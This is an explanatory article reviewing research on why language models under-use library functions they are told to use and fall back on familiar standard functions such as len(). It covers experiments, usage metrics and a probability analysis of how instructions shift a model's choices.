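# Why language models under-use functions supplied in their prompt and fall back on their own coding habits

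## What it means to give a model a library and require its use

Large language models, the kind of system behind ChatGPT and Claude, can write computer programs from instructions in ordinary language. A company usually has a large stock of its own code, and a developer who asks a model for a new feature will often give it some of that code and tell it to build on it. Models don't follow this instruction consistently. The new program may call the developer's code, but it may also contain a second version of the same logic, or use a standard function that does the same job. Much of the discussion goes back to Patel, Reddy and colleagues (2023), who found in *Evaluating In-Context Learning of Libraries for Code Generation* that models solved fewer programming problems when the prompt required them to use particular functions. Ma, Wang and colleagues (2026) found in *Do Coding Agents Reuse Existing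 Code or Reinvent the Wheel?* that 2026 systems still rewrote functions that their projects already contained.

### How a model writes code

A language model produces text one token at a time. A token is a short string of characters: a word, a fragment of a word, a bracket. At every position the model assigns a probability to each token that could come next, the software around it draws one, and the process repeats with the text now one token longer. If a program C consists of the tokens c₁, c₂, …, cₙ, the chance that the model writes exactly that program is a product:

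p(C | prompt) = p(c₁ | prompt) × p(c₂ | prompt, c₁) × … × p(cₙ | prompt, c₁, …, cₙ₋₁)

The model's weights and the text so far determine every factor in it. The weights are numbers that training has adjusted and that stay fixed while the model works. The text so far is the prompt and whatever the model has already written.

A model's coding habits come from its weights. *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code* (Chen, Tworek and colleagues, 2021) describes Codex, an early OpenAI code model that learned from 159 gigabytes of Python files gathered from public repositories. Any large sample of public Python contains the same few standard functions many times. A model's habitual code for a task is the code it would write if nobody supplied or required anything. The prior of a piece of code is the probability that training alone gives it, before accounting for the prompt's special instructions.

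A requirement in the prompt changes the probabilities of individual tokens, and the product of these is the probability of the whole program. *Function-constrained Program Synthesis* (Hajali and Budvytis, 2023) describes code generation under such a requirement as sampling a program from the model's distribution, given a prompt that lists the permitted functions. The list makes some programs more likely and others less likely, but it makes none impossible unless the developer adds separate software that blocks the forbidden tokens.

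### Functions, and the ways to supply one

A function is a named piece of code. Other code can call it by writing its name with its inputs, called arguments, in brackets, and gets a result back. Python's built-in len() takes a list or a string and returns the number of items in it, so len([4, 7, 9]) gives 3. A library is a collection of functions. To use one, a programmer needs to know its API (application programming interface), which consists of the functions' names, the arguments they take and what they return.

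Suppose a project has its own get_length(), one of 21 replicas of common Python functions that Hajali and Budvytis wrote. It does the same job as len() by starting a counter at zero, adding one for every item and returning the total. Hardly anyone would need this function in practice, but it makes a good example because it is simple. If a model's program doesn't call it, the reason isn't that the task was too hard for the model.

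Patel and colleagues compared three ways of telling a model about a function. A description gives the function's name, the types of its arguments and result, and a sentence or two on what it does. For get_length(), that sentence might be "takes a list or a string, returns the number of items as a whole number". The source code shows how the function works, which for get_length() is a counting loop. Worked examples pair a small task with a line or two of code that solves it by calling the function, such as "count the guests" with get_length(guests). Most libraries already have descriptions and source code, but somebody has to produce the worked examples. A supplied function is one given to the model in any of these ways.

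Language models now often work as coding agents, which read files, run commands and edit code over many steps. The functions supplied to an agent may be anywhere in the project's files, so the agent has to find them before it can use them. Developers put their standing instructions in a text file that the agent loads with each session. *Agent READMEs* (2025), a survey of such files, gives CLAUDE.md (for Anthropic's Claude Code) and AGENTS.md (for OpenAI's Codex agent, which shares its name with an earlier model) as common examples. AI code editors such as Cursor similarly insert the relevant rules into the text that the model receives. Cai, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Rule Taxonomy and Evolution in AI IDEs*, collected 7,310 rules from 83 open-source projects. Some cover formatting or commit messages, while others specify the framework or the exact version of a library to import. Of the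 99 developers who answered their survey, 78% gave correcting AI errors as a reason for changing their rules.

A mandate is an instruction that a program must use certain functions or libraries, or must avoid others. Patel and colleagues told the model in their prompts that it "must compulsorily call these functions". Hajali and Budvytis listed the permitted functions and, separately, the forbidden ones, including len(). Tang (2026), in *Compact Constraint Encoding for LLM Code Generation*, gives examples closer to daily work, such as a web page that must use one styling system and avoid a popular rival, and must implement drag-and-drop with the browser's own features instead of an add-on library. Requiring and forbidding are separate demands, and a program can meet one while breaking the other, for example by calling both the required get_length() and the forbidden len().

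Developers require the use of their internal libraries partly because the code in them has already passed a security review. The draft of *Secure Software Development Framework (SSDF) Version 1.2* (2025), from the US standards agency NIST, recommends reusing such components instead of duplicating their functionality, and suggests designating which ones new software must include. Developers also want to fix each bug in one place. As Ma and colleagues point out, every duplicate means applying the same fix twice.

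### Available, replaceable or indispensable

How strongly a supplied function constrains a model depends on what the model could do without it. Sometimes the function is merely available. For example, a project may contain get_length() but have no rule that mentions it, and a program that uses len() instead breaks nothing. The developer may regret the duplication, but the model has not disobeyed any instruction.

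Some library functions have no substitute in standard Python, such as those that provide the only access to a company's customer records. Patel and colleagues tested a case of this kind with VisProg, a library of 20 modules for tasks such as editing a photograph on request. A model can still fall back on its coding habits here, but the mistake tends to cause a visible error. *Learning from Execution* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes a model working with ndonnx, a library for arrays of numbers that is too new for most models to know well. The model used len() to check the size of an ndonnx array, as it would for an ordinary Python list. These arrays do not support len(), and the program stopped with an error message to that effect. A developer, or an agent that runs its own code, can act on such a message.

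A required function is hardest to enforce when the model could do without it. Here the project requires get_length(), although len() would give the same answer for every list and string. The model learned to use len() in training, and only a line in the prompt tells it to use get_length() instead. A bypass, meaning a solution that does the job without calling the supplied function, also causes no errors, so an agent that tests its own work will find no reason to revise it. This case therefore best shows how much an instruction can do against a habit, because a model that writes len() is clearly able to solve the task and has failed only to follow the instruction.

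### Four steps at which use can fail

Take a small task. A developer wants a function too_long(text) that returns True when a text has more than 100 words. The project requires get_length() wherever a program counts items, and forbids len(). In Python, text.split() turns a text into a list of its words, so the developer hopes for this line:

`return get_length(text.split()) > 100`

To solve a task with get_length(), a model has to find the function, choose it over its habitual code, call it correctly, and build a correct program around the call. The model can fail in a different way at each step.

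| Step that fails | What the model writes | Calls get_length()? | Passes the tests? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Finding | `len(text.split()) > 100`, without having opened the file that defines get_length() | No | Yes |
| Choosing | `len(text.split()) > 100`, or its own counting loop, after reading get_length() | No | Yes |
| Calling | `get_length(text) > 100`, which counts characters instead of words | Yes | No |
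| Building | `get_length(text.split()) >= 100` | Yes | Only if no test uses a text of exactly 100 words |

An agent that never found a function and an agent that found it but chose not to use it can write identical code. Telling these failures apart requires a record of what the agent opened, which Ma and colleagues keep. If the agent read at least one line of the function's body during the task but did not call it, they attribute the failure to the agent's decision. If it neither read nor called the function, they attribute the failure to exploration. The distinction matters because better search can only help with functions the agent never saw. Researchers can also remove the search problem by putting the correct documentation for every function the task needs into the prompt, which they call oracle documentation.

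A model commonly bypasses the library in two ways at the choosing step. It may call len(), or it may write a loop that counts the words, which amounts to rewriting the supplied get_length(). A developer who searches the program for forbidden names will catch len() but miss the loop.

Some wrong calls run without an error, as when a program uses get_length(text) and treats a text of 20 or 30 words as too long. Others crash at once. *To See is Not to Master* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes a small open model, DeepSeek-Coder-6.7B, that had the documentation of ndonnx.where() in its prompt. The function needs a condition and two values to choose between, but the model passed it only the condition.

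A program can use the required function correctly and still be wrong, as happened in a test with get_length(). Hajali and Budvytis asked GPT-3.5, a model from 2022, to write a program that checks whether a string b, or any rotation of b, occurs inside a string a. (A rotation moves letters from the front to the end, so "baa" becomes "aab" and then "aba".) Without the requirement to use get_length(), the model wrote a correct program with len(). With the requirement, it called get_length() correctly twice, but then joined a to a copy of itself and looked for b in the result, which checks rotations of a instead of b. With a = "abab" and b = "baa", the program returns False, although the rotation "aba" occurs in "abab". One example cannot prove that the requirement caused the error.

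Li and colleagues divide such errors more finely, into mistakes with a single function, mistakes in passing one function's result to the next, and wrong plans for the whole task. In the scheme used here, the first kind belongs to calling and the other two to building.

The four steps are categories of failure, not a sequence that a model must go through internally. Ma and colleagues saw agents call functions whose source they had not opened during the task, plausibly because earlier code in the project already called them. One kind of failure can also end up looking like another. For example, an agent that gets an error from a bad call to get_length() may replace the line with len(), and the finished program will then look like a failure to choose.

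### What a passing test shows

Most of the experiments in this field score programs by running them. The method became standard with Chen and colleagues, who wrote 164 small programming problems, the HumanEval set, with an average of 7.7 unit tests each. A unit test feeds the program an input and compares the output with the right answer, and a program counts as correct only if it passes all of them. Their measure, pass@k, is the share of problems for which at least one of k generated programs is correct. To estimate it they generated n programs per problem, counted the number c that passed, and averaged this quantity over all problems:

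1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k)

C(n, k) is the number of ways to pick k programs out of n, so the fraction is the chance that all k picks are failures. For k = 1 the expression simplifies to c/n, so a problem where 50 of 200 programs pass contributes 0.25. pass@1 is the share of tasks that a model solves, on average, with a single program.

Chen and colleagues preferred tests to comparison with a reference solution because many different programs do the same thing, and a text comparison cannot allow for them all. But when a developer requires a particular function, tests of outputs cannot show whether a program used it, because programs with len() and with get_length() return the same outputs. Zhang and colleagues found that even when they designed tasks around an unfamiliar library, models solved some of them with standalone code that didn't use it. Tang describes the gap as the difference between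 "does it work?" and "does it follow the rules?", and existing benchmarks mostly test whether the code works.

Studies that require a model to use a library therefore need a second figure, the usage rate, which they define in different ways. Hajali and Budvytis measure the share of programs that call at least one supplied function. Ma and colleagues measure the share of the target functions that a program calls, so an agent that calls two of four and rewrites the others scores one half, even if every test passes. Patel and colleagues set a stricter condition, because a program can call get_length(), ignore the result and use len() instead. They replaced the supplied function with a dummy that always returns the same value, and counted the function as used only if the program's output changed. This test can still miss a function that affects the output only for inputs the researchers did not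 try.

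## The first experiments: less accuracy and uneven compliance

In 2023, two research groups tested how requiring OpenAI's GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 to use supplied functions affected the accuracy of their code. Patel and colleagues gave ordinary Python functions meaningless names and required the models to call them when solving contest problems. Hajali and Budvytis rewrote 21 common functions by hand, gave the models these copies and forbade the originals. In both experiments, the models wrote fewer correct programs when they were required to use the supplied functions. The studies differ on how often GPT-3.5 used those functions, and neither isolates the reason for the lost accuracy.

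### Known functions under unknown names

Patel and colleagues took 15,000 problems from CodeContests and APPS, two collections of programming-contest tasks with tests and example solutions. They noted which functions the solutions used and required the model to use the same ones. These functions came from existing Python libraries in 12,000 tasks and were defined in the solutions themselves in the other 3,000. They replaced every function name with a random string, so one prompt introduces fubba() for taking a square root and snxlt() for rounding a number down. The name snxlt() can't have appeared in the model's training data, so the model has to learn the function's purpose from the prompt. But the training data contains many Python programs that round numbers down with math.floor().

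Depending on the run, each function came with a description, its source code or five worked examples. The researchers copied the descriptions of library functions from public documentation and had GPT-4 write the rest. To check GPT-4's descriptions, they had it rewrite each function from the description alone. They then put the new version into the original solution and ran the tests. If a description had left out an essential detail, the rewritten function would probably fail.

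Both models solved significantly fewer problems when required to use the supplied functions. This score depends only on the tests, so a program that passed them counted as correct even if it ignored the required functions. Accuracy was similar whether the prompt presented the functions through descriptions, source code or worked examples.

To test whether the programs used the functions, Patel and colleagues replaced the functions with their stand-in, which returns a constant, and checked whether the outputs changed. They call the resulting share Function Usage % and describe the test as an approximation, because it is hard in general to prove that an output depends on a function. They don't specify how they score a program that uses only one of three required functions.

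The table gives their usage figures. The last column is a calculation from the other two.

| Model | Form of the supplied function | Share of all programs that use it | Share of correct programs that use it | Accuracy of users relative to non-users |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-4 | Worked examples | 89.92% | 90.11% | 1.02 |
| GPT-4 | Description | 83.22% | 82.74% | 0.97 |
| GPT-4 | Source code | 85.38% | 84.76% | 0.95 |
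| GPT-3.5 | Worked examples | 20.25% | 17.23% | 0.82 |
| GPT-3.5 | Description | 27.03% | 18.39% | 0.61 |
| GPT-3.5 | Source code | 19.13% | 15.79% | 0.79 |

A model required to use the supplied functions may therefore neglect them, write worse programs, or both. GPT-4 used the functions in 83 to 90% of its programs but still became less accurate. GPT-3.5 also became less accurate, although it used them in only 19 to 27% of its programs.

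GPT-3.5's result seems odd, because a function can't break a program that doesn't use it. The test may have missed some use, since a program that crashes for an unrelated reason produces no output with either version of the function and is counted as not using it. But this can't be the main explanation, because usage was even lower, at 16 to 18%, among the programs that passed all their tests. The extra text in the prompt may also have lowered accuracy by itself. Patel and colleagues report no run in which the prompt described the functions but made using them optional, so their results can't separate the effect of requiring the functions from the effect of a longer prompt.

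The last column compares the accuracy of programs that used the function with that of programs that didn't. If a is the share of all programs that use the function, and c is the share of correct programs that do, Bayes' rule gives the ratio:

accuracy of users / accuracy of non-users = (c / a) ÷ ((1 − c) / (1 − a))

With descriptions, GPT-3.5's programs that used the function were correct only 0.61 times as often as those that didn't. For GPT-4, the two groups did about equally well. GPT-3.5 may have used the functions poorly, in addition to tending not to use them. It may also have used them mostly on harder problems, which the figures can't rule out. For both models, the true loss of accuracy from using the function may be larger than the table suggests, because the programs that didn't use it include some that crashed, which lowers that group's accuracy.

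### Requirements that don't fit the problem

The two contest prompts that Patel and colleagues print suggest that some accuracy may also be lost because a prompt can require functions the problem doesn't need. In the first, the program has to decide whether reversing some part of a string can make it come earlier in alphabetical order. The simplest solution looks for two neighbouring letters in the wrong order and reverses them. The prompt requires two functions, xxqev(), which adds an item to a heap (a structure for retrieving the smallest item quickly), and adygr(), which picks a random element from a list. The problem needs neither, though somebody's solution presumably used both.

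A model in this position has poor options. It can write the simple solution and break the mandate. It can call adygr() and ignore the result, which satisfies the wording of the prompt but counts as non-use in the stand-in test. Or it can write a more complicated program in which a random choice matters, and risk getting it wrong.

In the second problem, robots in a row pronounce identifiers in a game, and the program has to find the k-th identifier pronounced. The required functions include fubba(), which takes a square root, and snxlt(), which rounds down. According to its description, fubba() returns a complex number even when the root is real. Python can't round a complex number down, so snxlt(fubba(x)) stops with an error unless the program extracts the real part first. A programmer who used math.sqrt() out of habit would not get this error.

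Patel and colleagues don't count how many of their tasks have such requirements. They report that most failures under the mandate came from applying the supplied function incorrectly, with no more specific pattern. In the four-step scheme these are failures of calling, which are more likely when the function suits the problem badly.

### A library without a rival

The same paper's tests with VisProg, the image library with no substitute in standard Python, gave different results. On GQA, a set of questions about photographs, GPT-4 answered 51.1% correctly with worked examples in its prompt, 52.5% with descriptions alone and 49.1% with source code alone. It got 28.6% when it had to guess from the question without any library, so it could evidently learn unfamiliar functions from their documentation. GPT-3.5 matched GPT-4 with worked examples (51.4%) but fell to 36.8% with descriptions.

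VisProg was already public, so the models might have known it from training. To test this, the researchers aliased the modules, first with synonyms and then with random strings. These are the GQA scores with worked examples:

| Model | Original names | Synonyms | Random strings |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-4 | 51.1% | 49.2% | 48.6% |
| GPT-3.5 | 51.4% | 33.7% | 32.4% |
| Llama-2-70B (an open model from Meta) | 35.8% | 33.9% | 28.7% |

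GPT-4 lost 2.5 points under random names. Its largest loss in any of these aliasing tests was 5.7 points, on a task that involves labelling people and objects in pictures. GPT-3.5 lost 19 points on GQA, and most of that loss appeared as soon as synonyms replaced the original names. Patel and colleagues conclude that some familiarity with VisProg had helped GPT-3.5.

Strange names alone therefore didn't stop GPT-4 from using a library, so the competing standard functions are a plausible cause of the trouble with the contest problems. The comparison is loose, though, because VisProg programs are short sequences of calls, while contest problems need an algorithm, and a longer program gives a model more chances to go wrong.

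A third experiment used the proof language Isabelle. GPT-4 proved 27.9% of 140 algebra problems with no information about the language, but only 15.0% when the prompt described 12 keywords. One of its faulty proofs used "hence", a word that wasn't among the 12. Patel and colleagues don't discuss the drop, but it resembles the result with contest problems, in that GPT-4 did better when it could write the language as it had learned it in training. GPT-3.5 improved with the description, from 2.1% to 7.9%.

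### Twenty-one replicas

Without restrictions, GPT-3.5 had solved 69 HumanEval problems with programs that called at least one ordinary Python function. Hajali and Budvytis wrote a replica of every function in those solutions and gave each a new but descriptive name, so sum() became compute_sum() and sorted() became sort_list(). The most frequent original was len(), which appeared in 35 of the solutions. The prompt contained the replicas' source code, the names of the forbidden originals and an instruction to use only the supplied functions.

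Their utilization rate is the share of programs that call at least one supplied function. They paired it with a measure of violations:

non-compliance rate = programs that call at least one forbidden function / all programs

The paper describes this second rate as covering any function that the prompt doesn't provide. The formula in Hajali's Cambridge thesis, the longer work on which the paper is based, is narrower and counts only functions on the forbidden list.

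On HumanEval's 164 problems, GPT-4 had a utilization rate of 92.1% and a non-compliance rate of 42.7%. About 151 of its programs called a replica and about 70 called a forbidden original, so at least 57 did both. A single call to get_length() is enough for a program to count as using the supplied functions, even if it also calls len() three times.

For the thesis, Hajali also tried five versions of the prompt. Naming the forbidden functions reduced violations, but even with the best prompt and model, the non-compliance rate was more than half the rate with no mandate. GPT-4 used the replicas more than GPT-3.5 did, but it was hardly better at avoiding the originals.

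GPT-3.5 called replicas in a majority of its programs under nearly every prompt, far more than the 19 to 27% that Patel and colleagues measured for the same model family. Part of the gap arises because Patel and colleagues counted a call only if it affected the output, while the replica experiment counted any call. The tasks also differ. A name like compute_sum() makes it clear when to use the function, and nearly every program has some use for a replica of len(), whereas few need a heap. GPT-3.5's low use of supplied functions in the contest problems was therefore not a fixed property of the model.

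### How much of the lost accuracy is selection

Hajali and Budvytis didn't mark programs wrong for calling forbidden functions, so their accuracy scores, like those for the contest problems, depend only on whether the programs passed the tests. The scores are pass@1.

| Model | Problems | Without mandate | With mandate | Change in points |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-4 | All 164 in HumanEval | 85.4% | 73.9% | −11.5 |
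| GPT-3.5 | All 164 in HumanEval | 71.3% | 65.8% | −5.5 |
| GPT-4 | The 69 behind the replicas | 94.2% | 78.2% | −16.0 |
| GPT-3.5 | The 69 behind the replicas | 100% | 75.3% | −24.7 |
| GPT-3.5 | 1,329 from APPS | 100% | 10.4% | −89.6 |

In their conclusion, they give the drop as 11 to 89% across datasets. This range excludes the smallest drop in their table, GPT-3.5's loss of 5.5 points on all of HumanEval.

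The two largest drops both start from 100% because the researchers had picked problems that GPT-3.5 had just solved. Some of those successes were lucky. A model that always solves 60 of 100 problems and has an even chance on each of the other 40 will solve about 80 on a first run. If only those 80 are run again, it will solve about 70, made up of the 60 safe ones and half of the 20 lucky ones. Accuracy seems to fall from 100% to 87.5%, although the model is as good as before. The researchers set the model to choose its most probable token each time, so an identical prompt gives much the same answer, but a changed prompt can still change the result on borderline problems in either direction.

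We can check this against the HumanEval scores, which convert to 117 of 164 problems solved by GPT-3.5 without the mandate and 108 with it, a net loss of 9. It lost 17 on the selected 69, so it must have gained about 8 on the other 95, going from 48 solved to 56. Selection would produce that gain, because the 95 include every problem GPT-3.5 failed the first time, and some of those failures were bad luck. The gain would not appear if the mandate had simply made GPT-3.5 a worse programmer.

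Another test in Hajali's thesis supports the same conclusion. Hajali enforced the replicas in stages, each covering about a quarter of the function uses in the 69 solutions. Most of the drop in accuracy came with the first stage, and the later stages changed accuracy little or even raised it. Hajali concludes that imposing a constraint lowers accuracy, whatever the constraint's size, but selection would also produce a sudden drop at the first change of prompt. With all 21 replicas in place, changing only their order in the prompt moved accuracy by about 5 points in either direction, so GPT-3.5's loss of 5.5 points on the full benchmark is hard to distinguish from noise.

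GPT-4's results are better evidence because the problems weren't selected based on which ones GPT-4 had solved. It solved fewer problems in both parts of HumanEval, falling from 65 to 54 of the 69 problems and from 75 to 67 of the other 95. The overall loss of 11.5 points is the most trustworthy figure in the table, although it comes from a single run.

The APPS result deserves the least weight. The researchers suspect that GPT-3.5's original successes there were unstable. They also describe the 1,329 problems inconsistently. In the main text and the table, GPT-3.5 solves all of them without the mandate, but in an appendix they are problems it does not pass. If the appendix were right, the 10.4% result would be an improvement.

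### Do the replicas match their originals?

Hajali and Budvytis set themselves the rule that each replica must do the same as its original. Their published code breaks the rule in several places:

| Operation | Original | Replica |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Round 2.5 | round(2.5) gives 2, because Python rounds halves to the even number | round_number(2.5) gives 3 |
| Take the square root of 0 | math.sqrt(0) gives 0.0 | get_square_root(0) divides by zero and crashes |
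| Add an item to a set | set() returns a set, which has an add() method | create_set() returns the keys of a dictionary, which have no add() |
| Find the smallest item in a set | min(set([3, 1])) gives 1 | get_minimum(create_set([3, 1])) crashes |
| Read a binary number | int("101", 2) gives 5 | cast_to_int() accepts only one argument |
| Sort 100,000 numbers | sorted() needs fewer than 2 million comparisons | sort_list() needs about 10 billion |

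A model that used get_minimum() as if it were min() could therefore write a sensible program that failed. The replicas' source code was in the prompt, so a model could have found the differences by reading it carefully, but that is harder than using a function that behaves as its name suggests.

These mismatches seem to have mattered little on HumanEval. GPT-3.5 failed 17 of the 69 problems under the mandate. Hajali and Budvytis found no syntax errors in those programs and classed all 17 failures as errors of logic. One program did not account for leap years, another picked the items at odd positions instead of even ones, and a third shifted letters past the end of the alphabet without wrapping around. None of these mistakes has an obvious link to a replica. The researchers attributed one failure to a misunderstood replica, because the program left the prefix "0b" on the result of convert_to_binary().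 But Python's own bin() adds the same prefix.

The supplied functions may have contributed to the errors in two other programs. One rounded up where it should have rounded down, and the replicas included a function for rounding up but none for rounding down. The other mishandled duplicate values, which GPT-3.5's original solution had removed by converting the list to a set. Most of the 17 are failures of building, whereas the contest problems mainly produced failures of calling. The replicas' plain names and simple tasks probably explain much of that difference.

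APPS tasks, by contrast, can have very long inputs. One APPS problem in the thesis allows a string of 500,000 characters, and a correct program that calls sort_list() on a list of that size would run for hours. Some of the functions permitted for APPS were also incompatible with each other. GPT-3.5 kept using functions such as int() and map() to read its input, whatever the prompt required, so Hajali put six originals back on the permitted list. But the list still included get_minimum(), which can't handle what the original map() returns. Contest programs often find the smallest number in a line of input with min(map(int, input().split())), and this line crashes if get_minimum() replaces min(). The researchers didn't analyse any APPS failures, so the share of the collapse that comes from slow or incompatible replicas is unknown.

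### The memorization hypothesis

Patel and colleagues suggest that the models had memorized how to program with standard functions and found it hard to learn new ones that do similar work. In the terms used here, the prior for the habitual code outweighs the instruction. Hajali and Budvytis similarly blame the drop on forcing a model to use functions that it hasn't seen in training. (They then recovered some of the lost accuracy by having a model write extra helper functions.)

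The hypothesis explains well why the models kept using forbidden functions. GPT-4 still called len() and similar functions in more than 40% of its programs, and GPT-3.5 stuck to its usual ways of reading input so persistently that the researchers relaxed their rules. The hypothesis also fits the contrast with VisProg, where the models had no standard functions to fall back on and GPT-4 handled random names well. It explains less well why a program would forget leap years, or why GPT-3.5 was less accurate on contest problems when it mostly wrote its usual code anyway.

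Neither group ran the most direct test, which would be to require the same functions under their real names. If a model did as badly when told to use math.floor() as when told to use snxlt(), the main cause would be having to build a program around a prescribed function, not memorized names. The contest data allow a second test. Most models would have no strong habit to overcome with user-defined functions, so if habit causes the loss, it should be smaller on the 3,000 tasks that use them than on the 12,000 with library functions. Patel and colleagues offer the hypothesis but pool the two sets of tasks in their usage figures and don't compare them. In the thesis, Hajali defines a non-compliance rate for single functions, which could show whether models are most likely to keep using the functions they saw most in training, but reports only the pooled rate.

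Training to follow instructions also seems to matter. Patel and colleagues attribute the large gap in usage between GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 to a difference in how well the two models follow instructions. Le Hai, Nguyen and Bui (2024) found a similar contrast among 18 models writing code for existing projects. Models with only general pretraining often reimplemented functions the project already supplied, while instruction-tuned models made better use of them but sometimes added needless complexity. Later training has not removed the problem, since Ma and colleagues still found agents rewriting existing functions in 2026.

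## Why familiar code is the more probable continuation

Patel and colleagues attributed models' trouble with renamed functions to memorization. Training may have made len() so probable that it stays more probable than get_length() even after an instruction to use get_length(). Other experiments tested the idea more directly by giving familiar names and symbols new meanings and checking which meaning a model follows. The models of 2023 nearly always followed the old one. The strongest models of 2026 rarely fail on a simple redefinition, but weaker models still do, and even models that handle short programs well have failed on long ones.

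### The odds at a single call

Suppose a model is writing too_long(text) and has reached the point where it must name a function that counts the words. Leave aside every continuation except get_length() and len(). The odds of the supplied function are its probability divided by that of len(), and an instruction to use get_length() multiplies these odds by some factor k:

odds with the instruction = odds without the instruction × k

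The odds without the instruction are the prior odds. By Bayes' rule, k is the number of times as likely the instruction is to appear in a text that continues with get_length() as in one that continues with len(), within the kind of text the model has learned to predict.

Say that without the instruction the model would write get_length() 2% of the time and len() 98% of the time. The odds are 2/98, or about 0.02. If the instruction raises them a hundredfold, they become 2.04, which corresponds to a probability of 2.04/3.04, or about 67%. The instruction has had a large effect, and yet a third of the calls still go to len(). This table gives the probability of get_length() for other starting points and other values of k:

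| Without the instruction | k = 10 | k = 100 | k = 1,000 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 20% | 71% | 96% | 99.6% |
| 2% | 17% | 67% | 95% |
| 0.1% | 1% | 9% | 50% |

The same instruction can therefore work well for one function and badly for another. When a model under-uses a function, a developer can't tell from the usage rate alone whether the habit is strong or k is small.

These percentages assume that the software draws tokens at random. It can also take the most probable token every time, as it did in the experiment with the 21 replicas, and a token with a 67% chance is then certain to be chosen. Violations under that setting occur where the surrounding code makes the old name the most probable again.

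Goworek and Dubossarsky (2026), in *Lexical Redefinition Reveals Context-Sensitive Instruction Following*, measured probabilities of this kind for ordinary English words. They told Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct, an open model, to interpret one word as another. In one example, they told it to interpret "letter" as "mouse", then had it continue a sentence about a cat chasing something tiny and gray. Averaged over 870 pairs of words, the instruction raised the probability of the new word ("letter" in the example) from 0% to 59% and cut that of the old word ("mouse") from 18% to 2%. Because the 0% is rounded, k can't be calculated exactly, but these averages put it at about a thousand or more. An instruction can therefore greatly change a model's probabilities when it concerns a single word and comes right before the choice.

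### From one call to a whole program

A program usually contains several such choices. Suppose each program has two call sites (places where it needs one of the functions), and at each the model independently has a 75% chance of using the supplied function and otherwise uses a forbidden one. It would then use at least one supplied function in 1 − 0.25² ≈ 94% of programs and at least one forbidden function in 1 − 0.75² ≈ 44%. GPT-4's measured rates with the replicas were 92.1% and 42.7%.

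The match is only an illustration, because the calculation has two adjustable numbers, the chance of complying and the number of call sites, which can be chosen to fit the two measurements. GPT-4 may instead have replaced some functions, such as sum(), nearly always and others rarely, which would also produce programs that mix replicas with originals.

Strict compliance is hard to get in longer programs because every call must comply. If the model complies 75% of the time at each call, only about 6% of programs with ten call sites would avoid the forbidden functions altogether. For 95% of such programs to avoid them, the model would have to comply about 99.5% of the time at each call.

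Real calls are unlikely to be independent, because each one becomes part of the text that the model continues. Goworek and Dubossarsky instructed a model to read "letter" as "mouse", then inserted one ordinary sentence that used "mouse" in its normal sense. This made "mouse" the more likely completion again. Without the instruction, such sentences barely changed the model's predictions. The nearest equivalent in programming would be an earlier line that uses len(), perhaps one the model has just written. Nobody has shown that code behaves the same way, and the experiment covers only one mid-sized model, but it gives a reason to expect that one violation makes the next more likely.

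### When two built-in functions trade names

The cleanest test of the prior in code comes from Miceli-Barone, Barez and colleagues (2023), in *The Larger They Are, the Harder They Fail*. Python allows a program to reassign the names of its own built-in functions, so this line is legal:

`len, print = print, len`

Researchers took 1,000 functions from public GitHub projects, each of which used at least two built-in functions. Above each one, they added a line that swapped the names of two of these built-ins, so that, for example, print() returns the length of a list and len() shows text on the screen. They kept the function's first line and description, then compared two versions of the rest: the original code, which is wrong because it ignores the swap, and a corrected version that exchanges the two names throughout.

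The researchers calculated the probability that each model assigned to each version as a continuation, without having the model write anything. This removes most other reasons for failure. The two versions have the same logic and differ only in the two names, so bad planning can't lower a model's score.

Every completion model tested gave the wrong version the higher probability every time, for an accuracy of zero where guessing would give 50%. The models included several sizes of OpenAI's GPT-3 and Meta's OPT, as well as models trained mainly on code. In the GPT-3 and OPT families, larger models preferred the wrong version more strongly. The correlation between the logarithms of model size and of loss (a measure of how little probability the right version received) was 0.97 for GPT-3 and 0.94 for OPT. Among the code models, Salesforce's CodeGen did about equally badly at all sizes, and OpenAI's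 Codex seemed to improve with size, though it came in only two sizes. CodeGen models with extra training on Python did worse than those without it, as one would expect if Python habits cause the errors.

Chat models from OpenAI and Anthropic didn't report probabilities, so the researchers showed them both versions and asked which was correct. The Claude models chose correctly in 10 to 18% of cases, and GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 in under 4%. Random guessing would have scored about 50%, so these models were systematically choosing the familiar code.

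This result should be interpreted with care because the swap is a harsher test than a mandate. A mandate requires the model to write get_length() where it would have written len(), while the swap requires it to write a name that normally means something else. The wrong versions were also real public code, which may have appeared word for word in the models' training data. The odds also multiply across a function. If the right name has odds of 2 to 98 at each of three independent calls, the whole corrected version has odds of about 1 to 118,000. An instruction could therefore improve the odds at each call considerably and still leave the accuracy at zero.

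Two years later, Miceli Barone, Belle and Payani (2025), in *Program Semantic Inequivalence Game with Large Language Models*, repeated the multiple-choice version with two of OpenAI's small, cheaper models. GPT-4o-mini still chose correctly in only 1.65% of cases and GPT-4.1-nano in 2.80%. Asking the models to reason in writing before answering raised GPT-4.1-nano's accuracy to 14.35%, but GPT-4o-mini's only to 1.90%.

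### What scale did to the prior

Other research from the same period also looked at tasks on which larger models do worse. The Inverse Scaling Prize was a public contest to find such tasks. In *Inverse Scaling*, McKenzie, Lyzhov and colleagues (2023) describe the 11 winning tasks and attribute the worse performance on four of them to strong priors. In one of these, the model is asked for a quote ending in "heavy" and given the opening words "Absence makes the heart grow". In another, Redefine, the model is told to treat π as 462 and asked for its first digit.

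McKenzie and colleagues explain the failures as a conflict between the information in a model's weights and the information in its prompt. Larger models have learned the patterns in their training text better, and they seemed to rely more on those patterns and less on the prompt. On the Redefine task, the largest model in every family did worse than the smallest. Training models to follow instructions didn't reliably help. On a task that required copying sentences with their typing errors intact, some instruction-trained families declined more steeply with size than others did. But a few trends turned upward again among the largest models, so the decline may not be permanent.

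On Redefine, the trend has since reversed. *When Local Definitions Are Missing* (Wu and Xiao, 2026) gave the same 1,244 questions to newer models. OpenAI's GPT-6-astra followed the new meaning in 99.8% of them and GPT-5.6-terra in 95.0%. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash followed it in only 63.0%, so a recent model can still have the problem.

When Wu and Xiao removed the redefinition, both GPT models used the ordinary meaning about 98% of the time, so their starting odds were roughly the same as those of get_length() in the example above. If we treat these shares of questions as probabilities, k is around 900 for GPT-5.6-terra and more than 20,000 for GPT-6-astra. The gap between 95.0% and 99.8% would matter over a whole program, because ten independent choices would all succeed about 60% of the time at the lower rate and 98% at the higher one.

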